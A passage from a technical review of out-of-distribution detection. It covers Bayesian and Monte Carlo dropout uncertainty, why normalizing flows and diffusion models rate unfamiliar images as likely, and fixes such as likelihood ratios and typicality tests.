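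Averaging the logits over the sampled networks and taking the largest worked better still, with an AUROC of 0.935 on MNIST with 1,000 images and 0.926 on CIFAR-10. The same score from a single network gave 0.504 and 0.907. But for a score based on the distance to nearby training examples in logit space, the Bayesian version did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 (0.813) than the non-Bayesian version (0.818).

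The single-network baseline on MNIST was also erratic. Against Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, its softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.145 with 500 images, 0.858 with 1,000 and 0.717 with 5,000. The 0.145 means the network was usually more confident about Omniglot characters than about digits. Averaging many networks removes some of this instability. A deep ensemble might have done the same, but Raina and Schmah did not include one.

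The MNIST posterior was also not strictly the one given by Bayes' rule, because Raina and Schmah multiplied the KL term in the training objective by 0.1, which weakens the prior's influence. This may help explain why their results look better than those of Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, who found that HMC with an ordinary prior could do worse than MAP training when data were very scarce. With so little data, more combinations of pixels stay constant by chance, and more weights keep their random prior values.

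The results for mutual information are the hardest to reconcile with the usual argument for Bayesian detection. Mutual information subtracts the expected entropy of the sampled networks from the predictive entropy, which should improve detection if unfamiliar inputs make those networks disagree. On MNIST it made little difference. On CIFAR-10 it made detection much worse, and against a dataset of textures the AUROC fell from 0.969 for predictive entropy to 0.564 for mutual information. The sampled networks were mostly unsure about the textures individually, as was a single fine-tuned network, whose softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.959. Raina and Schmah attribute the failure to the simple Gaussian prior used for CIFAR-10, which may have left the sampled networks too similar to disagree.

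## What distribution does Monte Carlo dropout sample from?

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. During training, the network sets each unit's activation to zero with probability p, the dropout rate, and draws a new pattern of zeros, called a mask, for every example. It usually divides the remaining activations by 1 − p so that each activation's expected value stays the same. At test time, the network normally makes a single prediction with dropout switched off.

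Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on at test time. It passes the same input through the network T times with a new mask each time, averages the outputs and measures their spread. If four passes give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, the prediction is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.08. One can also compute the predictive entropy or mutual information by treating each mask as a sampled setting of the weights. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

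Monte Carlo dropout remains in use because it takes little extra work. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for example, applies it to an astronomical classifier and calls the variance over masks epistemic. That name is justified only if sampling masks approximates sampling from a posterior.

### Dropout training as variational inference

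Gal and Ghahramani's argument starts from the observation that dropping a unit has the same effect as zeroing all the weights that carry its output to the next layer. A mask therefore turns a layer's trained weight matrix M into a random matrix

W = M · diag(z)

where each entry of z is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. (The division by 1 − p only rescales M.) Taken over all layers, the random masks define a distribution over weights, q(θ), and training can change this distribution by changing M.

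The next step is to choose M by variational inference, whose objective combines the expected log-likelihood of the labels with a KL penalty for moving q away from the prior. The log-likelihood is a sum over training examples, and a single draw from q is enough to estimate each example's term. Ordinary dropout training computes this estimate when it runs an example through the network with a random mask and applies the usual classification loss.

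If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/l², the KL penalty for a layer is approximately (1 − p)l²‖M‖²/2, plus terms that don't depend on M. This is ordinary weight decay. Dividing everything by the number of training examples, N, gives the usual training loss for a classifier, with a weight-decay coefficient of

λ = (1 − p)l² / 2N

By this argument, anyone who had trained a network with dropout and weight decay had already fitted an approximate posterior. Gal and Ghahramani state the result for a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes that they approximate with a network with random weights.

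The formula for λ also shows what prior a training recipe implies. With p = 0.5 and λ = 0.0001, the prior variance is 250 for 10 training examples and 0.25 for 10,000. A prior should not depend on the number of observations, but practitioners who keep the same weight decay as their dataset grows unintentionally change the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani compared Monte Carlo dropout with an earlier form of variational inference and with probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method. Dropout gave the held-out data the highest average log-likelihood on all ten regression datasets. But they split each dataset at random, so the test inputs were in-distribution and the results don't show how the spread of predictions behaves on out-of-distribution inputs.

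### One weight, with few or many observations

The simplest possible dropout network has one weight w and one mask variable m, which is 1 with probability 1 − p. Its output is w·m·x/(1 − p), with mean wx and variance

w²x²p / (1 − p)

For w = 2, x = 1 and p = 0.5, the output is either 0 or 4 with equal probability, so the variance is 4. The formula does not include the number of observations, so the variance is 4 whether w was fitted to 10 points or to 10,000. With noise variance 1, a flat prior and all N observations at x = 1, the exact posterior variance is 1/N, which is 0.1 for 10 points and 0.0001 for 10,000.

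More data can still affect the spread by changing w. Averaged over masks, the squared error for a label y is (y − wx)² + w²x²p/(1 − p), so dropout training penalizes large weights for the spread they cause. If the labels at x = 1 average 4 and p = 0.5, the best w is 2, half the value that fits the labels, regardless of the number of observations.

A real network can reduce the variance without changing the mean by spreading the weight across many units. Suppose 100 units each have a weight of 0.02 and an independent mask. The mean output at x = 1 is still 2, but the effects of the masks partly cancel and the variance falls to 0.04.

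| Observations | Exact posterior variance | Dropout, one unit | Dropout, 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 4 | 0.04 |

With 100 units, the dropout variance is too small for 10 observations and far too large for 10,000. The variance depends on the dropout rate and on how the network divides its weight among units, neither of which measures how much evidence there is.

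In practice, people often choose the dropout rate for other reasons. Gillis and Trappenberg note that it controls both the strength of regularization and the size of the uncertainty. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports that accuracy was best at rates between 8% and 18%, and uses 12.5% because it gave the highest accuracy. Between 8% and 18%, p/(1 − p) rises from 0.087 to 0.22, so for fixed weights the variance in the one-weight example would grow by a factor of 2.5.

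### Is it Bayesian?

Ian Osband raised an early objection in a 2016 workshop paper. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues, 2021) summarizes it as the claim that Monte Carlo dropout approximates risk (roughly, aleatoric uncertainty) and not uncertainty (the epistemic kind).

The distinction matters most for an agent that learns by trying actions, because it should explore actions whose value is unknown, not ones whose results are merely noisy. Gal and Ghahramani trained a simulated agent that chose each action with a randomly masked network. It reached a given reward after 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an agent that explored by occasionally acting at random. After about 1,000 batches, the agent with the masked network seemed to stop improving, which they attributed to it still sampling random moves. A posterior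 that narrowed with experience would have made those moves rarer.

Osband is right that the spread need not shrink with data, but it is not a good measure of risk either. In the one-weight example, the variance is 4 however noisy the labels are. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, likewise found that the dropout variance did not resemble the known noise in their data, even when they supplied the noise level to the training loss.

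*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) examines the derivation itself. Its best-known objection is to the improper prior in variational Gaussian dropout, a different method that multiplies activations by Gaussian noise. That prior is proportional to 1/|w| and has infinite total mass, and the resulting posterior generally does too. Monte Carlo dropout avoids this problem because it uses an ordinary Gaussian prior.

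The KL divergence in the derivation is undefined because, for any trained M, q puts all its probability on a finite set of points, while a Gaussian prior gives every point probability zero. Gal and Ghahramani avoided this by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian. For one weight at 2 and a prior with variance 1, the KL divergence is 3.8 if the narrow Gaussian's standard deviation is 0.1 and 8.4 if it is 0.001, and it grows without limit as the width shrinks. But the part that depends on the weight's position, w²/2, is 2 at every width.

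Hron and colleagues proved that this works in general. Once the growing constant is subtracted, the divergence approaches a finite limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients with respect to the weights are those of dropout training. This repairs the derivation, but the quasi-KL divergence no longer has a lower bound of zero, so its value doesn't show how close q is to the posterior, and using it to choose the prior may give biased results. They left open whether minimizing this divergence gives a sensible approximation.

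In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) tested the dropout approximation on a problem where the exact posterior is known. They fitted a curve as a weighted sum of ten fixed bumps, so the exact posterior over the ten weights was a Gaussian. Dropout replaced it with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 points, one for each mask, and none of them gave the true curve. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation was infinite for dropout and 3.2 for a mean-field Gaussian.

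Giving the true weights zero probability is not a serious fault by itself, since a deep ensemble or any other finite set of networks does the same and can still predict well. The positions and probabilities of the points are more of a problem. Training fixes M, and every other point is M with some entries set to zero. Each point's probability depends only on how many units its mask drops. The method therefore produces many peaks even when the true posterior has only one.

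Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that dropout instead changes the model by giving each weight an on/off switch, with a prior probability p of being off. Training finds a single best value for each weight, and prediction samples the switches from their prior. On this reading, which fits the one-weight example, the data determine M but never make one mask more probable than another that drops the same number of units. The samples therefore come from a fitted network with parts removed at random, with a probability chosen in advance.

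Gal had considered a similar prior in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, where each row of a weight matrix is zero with some probability and is otherwise drawn from a Gaussian. He showed that a good approximate posterior for this model also sets rows to zero at random, which makes dropout's structure look less arbitrary. However, the probability of zeroing a row in this posterior depends on the weights learned for that row, whereas standard dropout uses the same rate for every row.

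### Learning the dropout rate

One can fit the dropout rate to the data instead of fixing it in advance. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept much of the objection to a fixed rate. They call a fixed rate a degeneracy because the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it also needs those weights to fit the data.

Their method treats p as another parameter of q. The KL term, which training divides by N, then includes the negative entropy of the masks:

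−K[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

where K is the number of inputs to the layer. This term favours p = 0.5, where the entropy is highest, and it matters more in large layers. As N grows, its influence fades and the loss on the training labels pushes p towards zero.

A mask entry is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient with respect to p. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation called the Concrete distribution. They draw a uniform random number u and compute

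z̃ = sigmoid((log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)) / t)

where t is a small constant and z̃ close to 1 means that the unit is dropped. With p = 0.2 and t = 0.1, u = 0.9 gives 0.9997 and u = 0.5 gives about 0.000001. Values of u above 0.8 give a z̃ above one half, so the unit is dropped about 20% of the time, and training can now adjust p by gradient descent.

On noisy points along a straight line, networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units learned dropout rates close to 0.5 with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The estimated epistemic uncertainty also fell. The rates moved in the right direction, but the change looks modest. In the one-weight example, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.2 divides the variance by 4, while going from 10 to 10,000 observations divides the exact posterior variance by 1,000. A weight of 2 would need a dropout rate of about 0.000025 to match the exact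 variance for 10,000 observations. The comparison is rough, since a large network averages over many units.

*Deep Insights* also reports mixed results from tuning the dropout rate. It proves that in linear regression, the best rate goes to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity. But in one test with a deep network and large assumed noise, a rate of 0.5 gave a better variational objective than no dropout, but a worse log-likelihood on test data. With less assumed noise, the objective and the test results agreed. One explanation Gal offers is that the dropout rate may be part of the model rather than the approximation, in which case the objective cannot validly be used to compare rates.

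A learned dropout rate is also the same for every input. In the one-weight example, changing p multiplies the variance at every input by the same factor, so the inputs' ranking by variance and therefore the AUROC stay the same. Deep networks are less simple, but OOD detection still depends less on the overall size of the spread than on whether it is larger on unfamiliar inputs.

### Spread away from the training data

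Gal and Ghahramani's early examples were encouraging. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Predictions beyond the end of the record were poor, but their spread grew with distance from the data when the network used ReLU units, though it stayed bounded with tanh units, whose activations level off. They also gradually rotated a handwritten 1 until the network classified it as a 5 and then as a 7. In between, the softmax probabilities varied widely from one dropout mask to another, even when some were very high.

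Djupskås and colleagues found much less evidence that dropout gives a useful spread. They fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with a gap in the middle of the range. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network sampled by a form of HMC were both more uncertain in the gap and outside the data, but the dropout network's variance stayed nearly constant everywhere. When they combined dropout networks trained from different random starting points, the variance did increase away from the data. Switching dropout off brought the shape of the ensemble's variance even closer to that of the Bayesian methods, so the useful variation came from the ensemble. The networks were small, with 32 units per layer and a fixed dropout rate of 0.15, so dropout might do better in other settings.

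Liu and colleagues first tested classifiers on two compact clusters of points in a plane, one per class, centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They measured uncertainty by predictive entropy. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel had high entropy everywhere far from the two clusters. Both Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian network trained with HMC had high entropy only near the boundary between the classes, and low entropy in many regions that contained no data.

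The network with 100 units suggests why dropout can do this even when its spread grows. Suppose its output is a logit for one of two classes. At x = 1 the logit has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2, and at x = 10 it has mean 20 and standard deviation 2. Although the spread is ten times larger at x = 10, even a logit five standard deviations below the mean there gives a probability of 0.99995. The network's predictions far from the data would be more uncertain in regression, but in classification they are less uncertain because nearly every mask gives the same confident answer. This may also explain why the carbon dioxide example looked better than the classification tests.

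In the second test, Liu and colleagues trained the models on only the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST. They then took an image x⁰ of a 0 and an image x¹ of a 1 and formed the mixtures t·x¹ + (1 − t)·x⁰, with t from −1 to 2. All methods were uncertain about the even blend (t = 0.5). When t was below 0 or above 1, so that the formula exaggerated one digit and subtracted the other, only the Gaussian process was uncertain. Dropout and Bayesian networks trained by HMC or mean-field variational inference were confident. Dropout did, however, detect the digits 2 to 9 as out-of-distribution.

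For the last test, Liu and colleagues trained a network with dropout on CIFAR-10 and gave it images from CIFAR-100. Averaging over 20 masks worked better than a single prediction, but the network still labelled many of the unfamiliar images confidently. They conclude that researchers should try to approximate Gaussian processes instead of Bayesian networks. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the RBF kernel measures distance between inputs directly, and D'Angelo and Henning showed that other kernels don't give the same behaviour. The HMC results also suggest that a more accurate posterior would not have fixed dropout's failures here.

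### Spread of the features

Dropout masks also change the network's intermediate activations, which may carry information that the softmax probabilities lose. In *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) run T passes and record, for each layer, the largest distance between any two of its activation vectors. A large distance means that the layer's representation of the input is unstable under dropout.

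Earlier work had used Euclidean distance, which can give the opposite of the expected result. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST until its accuracy levelled off at about 98.9%, then gave it images of letters. The last-layer vectors were less spread out for the letters than for the digits. Training ten times longer partly reversed this, but the two groups still overlapped considerably. Spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances, made the results stable under longer training, but the letters' vectors were again less spread out.

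The cause was the length of the vectors. Unfamiliar images tend to activate the network less strongly, and dropout multiplies activations by 0 or a constant, so shorter vectors move less. Suppose two passes give vectors of length 10 that are 10° apart for a digit, and vectors of length 4 that are 20° apart for an unfamiliar letter. The Euclidean distances are 1.74 and 1.39, so the digit appears less stable. Cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) ignores length and gives 0.015 for the digit and 0.060 for the letter.

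With cosine distance, the letters did have the larger spread, and the two groups separated better. Nguyen and colleagues added these distances to predictive entropy, mutual information and maximum softmax probability, and report better OOD detection for images, text and malware. The method needs no stored training data or fitted density, which helps where privacy rules or memory limits prevent keeping them. But it requires repeated forward passes, and it measures how much an input's features change when units are dropped, without comparing those features with those of training examples.

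## Why can a generative model rate unfamiliar images as more likely than its training images?

A posterior over weights has no term for how common an input is. Christopher Bishop proposed modeling this directly in 1994, by learning the density of the inputs, p(x), from the training data and flagging any input where the density is low. The method needs no labels. It flags these inputs because the classifier was trained on too few similar examples to be reliable there. Applying the method to images required models that could learn a density over thousands of pixel values.

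A normalizing flow is one such model. It is an invertible network f that maps an image x to a vector z of the same length, and training adjusts f so that the training images' vectors resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives an exact log-density:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of z under the Gaussian, which is highest at the origin. The second, called the volume term, is the logarithm of the factor by which f expands a small region around x. A large expansion means that f spreads out points that lay close together, so the original density was high there. Suppose the data are single numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and f multiplies them by 10. At x = 0 the Gaussian density is 0.40 and the expansion factor is 10, so p(x) is 4.0. The two terms are the logarithms of these factors, −0.92 and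 2.30, and they sum to a log-density of 1.38.

### House numbers and photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and computed the density it assigned to SVHN images, which show house numbers. They give results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical SVHN image had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical image from the training distribution.

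Glow also gave unfamiliar images higher densities when it was trained on clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits, and when it was trained on celebrity photographs (CelebA) and tested on SVHN. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, two other kinds of generative model, showed the same effect. However, a Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower densities than SVHN images. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, averaging five flows made almost no difference, and SVHN images had higher densities throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reports the same effect.

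At first, the volume term seemed to be the cause. SVHN images had slightly lower Gaussian densities than CIFAR-10 images, as they should, but much larger volume terms. Nalisnick and colleagues then built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10.

For this constant-volume flow they could derive why. They assumed that the two datasets have the same average image, which is roughly true, and approximated the log-density by a quadratic around it. The expected advantage of SVHN is then

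(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian, the α's depend on the flow's weights for the three colour channels, and the numbers measure how much less SVHN's pixel values vary than CIFAR-10's. No choice of weights makes this negative. In their phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance. The approximation is crude, but it predicts that pulling pixel values towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, and for both datasets it did.

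### Local correlations and simple images

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked at what flows learn. Glow and a similar flow, RealNVP, consist largely of coupling layers. Each coupling layer leaves part of the image unchanged and feeds that part to a small network, which outputs a shift t and a log-scale s for every value in the other part:

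y = (x + t) · exp(s)

The layer adds the sum of its s values to the volume term, so training rewards a large s. But a large s also pushes y far from the origin, where the Gaussian density is low, unless x + t is close to zero. The network therefore does best when −t accurately predicts the hidden pixel. If its predictions are typically off by 0.1, the layer can multiply the errors by 10 and gain 2.3 nats per value, while errors of 0.01 let it multiply by 100 and gain 4.6 nats.

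A model can predict a pixel from its neighbours without knowing what the picture shows, because adjacent pixels usually have similar colours in any picture. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images of clothing, and these networks accurately predicted hidden pixels in images of handwritten digits. They could do this even when a whole half of the image was hidden at a time, because the first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half and the next layer decoded it.

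When Kirichenko and colleagues forced the small networks inside the flows through a bottleneck of 50 or 10 dimensions, flows trained on clothing gave digits a much lower likelihood than clothing. For flows trained on CelebA, the bottleneck narrowed the gap, but SVHN images still had a slightly higher likelihood. Flows have enough capacity to separate two datasets, and they did so well when training explicitly lowered the likelihood of one of them. Ordinary training does not reward this separation. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density there is another that agrees with it on every training image and is arbitrarily high on any finite set of other images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the architecture and the training procedure determine which one the model learns.

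They also replaced the pixels with image embeddings, the 1,792 features that a network called EfficientNet computes after training on ImageNet. RealNVP flows fitted to the embeddings of SVHN or CelebA had AUROCs close to 1 against the other datasets. A flow fitted to CIFAR-10 embeddings usually rated CIFAR-10 images as more likely than SVHN images, but its AUROC was only 0.73, well below the 0.923 that Cao and Zhang obtained from an ordinary classifier's largest logit. The embeddings have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels. However, EfficientNet learned from labelled photographs, so its embeddings already contain information about which differences between images matter. Hybrid models also use this information, because they fit a flow to a classifier's own features.

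Simple images score highest, as they should if flows assign higher likelihood to predictable pixels. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) scored twelve datasets with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood and random noise the lowest. Averaging noise images over larger and larger blocks raised the likelihood at every step. They measured an image's complexity by its size in bits after lossless compression, for example with PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9. Compressed size alone would have detected OOD images about as well as the model did.

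Newer models and other kinds of data show similar effects. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that diffusion models give their highest densities to images that are blurry or look like cartoons, and that log-likelihood again correlates strongly with PNG file size. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on bacterial DNA and found that likelihood depended heavily on the share of the bases G and C in a sequence. Likelihood detected new classes of bacteria with an AUROC of 0.626.

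### Density and probability mass

Better architectures would not remove the whole problem, because a correct density can also be high where samples almost never fall. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32×32 colour image. Its log-density at distance r from the origin is a constant minus r²/2. The volume of a thin shell at that distance grows as r³⁰⁷¹, so the probability of landing in the shell is proportional to

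r³⁰⁷¹ exp(−r²/2)

The density of a sample's distance r from the origin is largest at r = √3071, or about 55.4. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 from the origin, and fewer than one in ten trillion lies within 50. Yet the log-density at the origin is about 1,536 nats (55.4²/2) higher than at a typical sample. If the Gaussian were a model of images centred on uniform grey, the grey image would have the highest density, but the model would almost never generate it.

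Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the SVHN result is therefore no paradox. Suppose the training data come from N(0, 1), the model has learned this density perfectly, and the OOD data come from N(0, ε²) with ε below 1. The expected log-density is then higher for the OOD data by (1 − ε²)/2. With ε = 0.9, the difference is 0.095 nats per dimension, or 292 nats over 3,072 independent dimensions, where the log-density of ID samples has a standard deviation of about 39 nats. Almost every OOD sample therefore scores above almost every ID sample, and the AUROC is practically zero even for a perfect model.

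Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a test for outliers, meaning points that are extreme for the training distribution. They object to using it to decide which of two distributions a point came from, because the second may produce no points that are extreme for the first. This distinction explains the toy example well, but it is less clear that it explains the SVHN result. A house number is nothing like a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, so a flow whose density depended on what pictures show might give it a low density.

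### Dependence on coordinates

A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how one measures volume. Suppose a pixel's brightness x is uniform between 0 and 1, and a second camera stores the same brightness as y = x². The density of y is 1/(2x). All pixels have equal density in the first format, but in the second, a dark pixel with x = 0.1 has density 5 and a bright one with x = 0.9 has density 0.56. The bright pixel looks unusual only in the second format, even though the scene is the same and neither format loses information.

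In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) turn this into a general argument. Under weak conditions, any distribution has an invertible map that makes it uniform, so every point has density 1 in the new coordinates. A change of coordinates can also rank the points in any order. If p is the original density, stretching a single coordinate by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at each point gives a new density of s(x), for any continuous score s that stays above some positive minimum. Fixing the distribution in advance, say as a standard Gaussian, doesn't prevent reordering, because in two or more dimensions there is always a continuous map that leaves the distribution unchanged while swapping the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier.

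They also give an example with ordinary pixels, of which most are near-black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but its stated densities require 1/1001.) White pixels stand out to the eye, but they fill such a small range of colours that their density equals that of the near-black ones. A density threshold therefore picks out only the dark grey pixels. One could reply that the grey pixels really are rarer. The example is better evidence that low density differs from what people find unusual than that the density is mistaken.

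*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example in which a change of variables makes the density of the ordinary data high where the anomalies are, so a search for low densities misses them.

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a method with unlimited data should give the same answer in any invertible coordinates, as an ideal classifier would. According to appliedAI TransferLab, reviewers rejected an earlier version of their paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. Even someone who rejects the principle and keeps using densities must still explain why pixel values, or some set of features, are the right coordinates for the anomalies of interest, and few who use pixels have done so.

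### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

One fix is to divide the model's density by a second density. If OOD inputs come from a known distribution p_out, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x) detects at least as many of them as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. The ratio also gives the best possible AUROC. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In the example with N(0, 0.9²), the ratio rises with distance from the origin, so it correctly treats points too near the centre as OOD, and the AUROC rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

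In practice, nobody knows p_out. Zhang and Wischik argue that most published fixes amount to choosing a proxy for it, which makes them instances of a principled method, although their inventors saw them as patches for a broken one. Plain likelihood is another instance, with a constant as the proxy. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) likewise shows that likelihood is the optimal detector when OOD data are uniformly distributed. Images drawn uniformly over pixel values look like television static, which explains why Serrà and colleagues found an AUROC of 1.000 against noise with the same models that failed on SVHN.

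Ren and colleagues obtained their proxy by training a second model on corrupted training data, in which they replaced a random share of each input's values, usually 10–20%. The corruption is meant to destroy the meaningful content but leave background statistics intact, so that the ratio of the two models' likelihoods cancels the background. This requires background and content to be independent and both models to capture the background equally well. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931. They chose the amount of corruption using other OOD data, here grey versions of CIFAR-10 images.

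Serrà and colleagues needed no second model. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with both terms in bits per dimension, where L(x) is the image's compressed size and a higher S means more OOD. It is a likelihood ratio that uses 2 to the power −L(x) as the proxy density. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.9. The photograph has S = −1.0 and the house number S = −0.5, so the house number now looks more unfamiliar although its likelihood is higher. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10.

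| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works very well where complexity was the problem and much less well on near-OOD data. The last row should be 0.5, because those images come from the training distribution. Serrà and colleagues used the training images themselves as the ID group, so part of Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 may only reflect that Glow had already seen those training images.

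A likelihood ratio is optimal when OOD inputs come from its proxy distribution, but it can do worse than likelihood alone when they don't. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) divides a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned language model by its likelihood under a general one. The ratio fixes some cases where likelihood alone has a very low AUROC, but likelihood alone did better on two collections of spam. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to evade filters, and a general language model is a poor proxy for such text. Zhang and Wischik acknowledge that finding a proxy for many kinds of OOD data is an open problem, so the ratio's optimality is a weaker reason to use it than their argument implies.

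### Typicality tests

Another repair takes the difference between density and mass as its starting point. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, the test computes

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |

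where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training set. The threshold comes from held-out ID images, which they resample into many batches of size M to see how large the difference gets by chance. In the Gaussian example, the test rejects the origin because its log-density is 1,536 nats from the average.

With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, with false alarms on about 1% of ID batches. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With a Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images had nearly the same distribution of log-likelihoods as the faces, so no batch size would have helped. Kirichenko and colleagues object that batches are rarely all ID or all OOD in practice.

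The test also checks only one number, the density. A vector whose first coordinate is 55.4 and whose other 3,071 are zero has the typical density of the Gaussian, though samples from the Gaussian look nothing like it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) instead uses a continuous flow to map an image to a noise vector, then applies a goodness-of-fit test to that vector. This test can detect the example above because 3,071 zeros fit a Gaussian very poorly. Like density, typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates, and in Le Lan and Dinh's uniform coordinates every input is typical.

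### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images and generates new ones by starting from pure noise. It also gives images a likelihood, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that even the exact likelihood has the same limitations as those of earlier models. Generating better images hasn't fixed out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and Li, Lu and colleagues found cases in which a worse density model detected OOD inputs better. To test whether the problem comes from modeling pixels, Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of a pretrained classifier instead.

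*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) contains the broadest recent comparison. It uses each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA in turn as in-distribution data, with the other three as out-of-distribution data. The table shows AUROC for some of the methods, all of which use diffusion models except the typicality test.

| Score | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
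|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.558 |
| Likelihood, corrected for complexity | 0.576 | 0.540 | 0.552 |
| Typicality test | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.558 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.618 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.876 |

Diffusion models no longer assign SVHN images a much higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but their likelihood is barely better than chance at telling the two datasets apart. The complexity correction that made Glow's likelihood work for this task does not help diffusion models.

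Reconstruction error works better. To compute it, one adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove it and measures how far the result is from the original. However, this score can also rank inputs the wrong way round, because some unfamiliar inputs are very easy to denoise. Suppose ID data lie at −1 and +1 and OOD data at 0. Heavy noise hides which of the two ID points an input came from, so the model minimises its expected squared error by outputting their average, 0. The squared error is then about 1 for ID inputs and about 0 for OOD ones. Javid and colleagues prove a general version of this for data on two parallel sheets.

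DUO adds a second score, the sensitivity of the model's intermediate features to small changes in the noisy input. In the example, this can reveal that the model gives weight to both −1 and +1 even when its output is close to 0. The method uses no OOD data, but it uses rotated and flipped copies of ID images as a proxy, picking the layer whose sensitivity best separates them from the originals. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, its AUROC is 0.839 against SVHN but only 0.544 against CelebA.

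## How does a hybrid model learn inputs and labels together?

A density model of the inputs supplies no labels, and an ordinary classifier supplies no density. A hybrid model supplies both by learning the joint distribution

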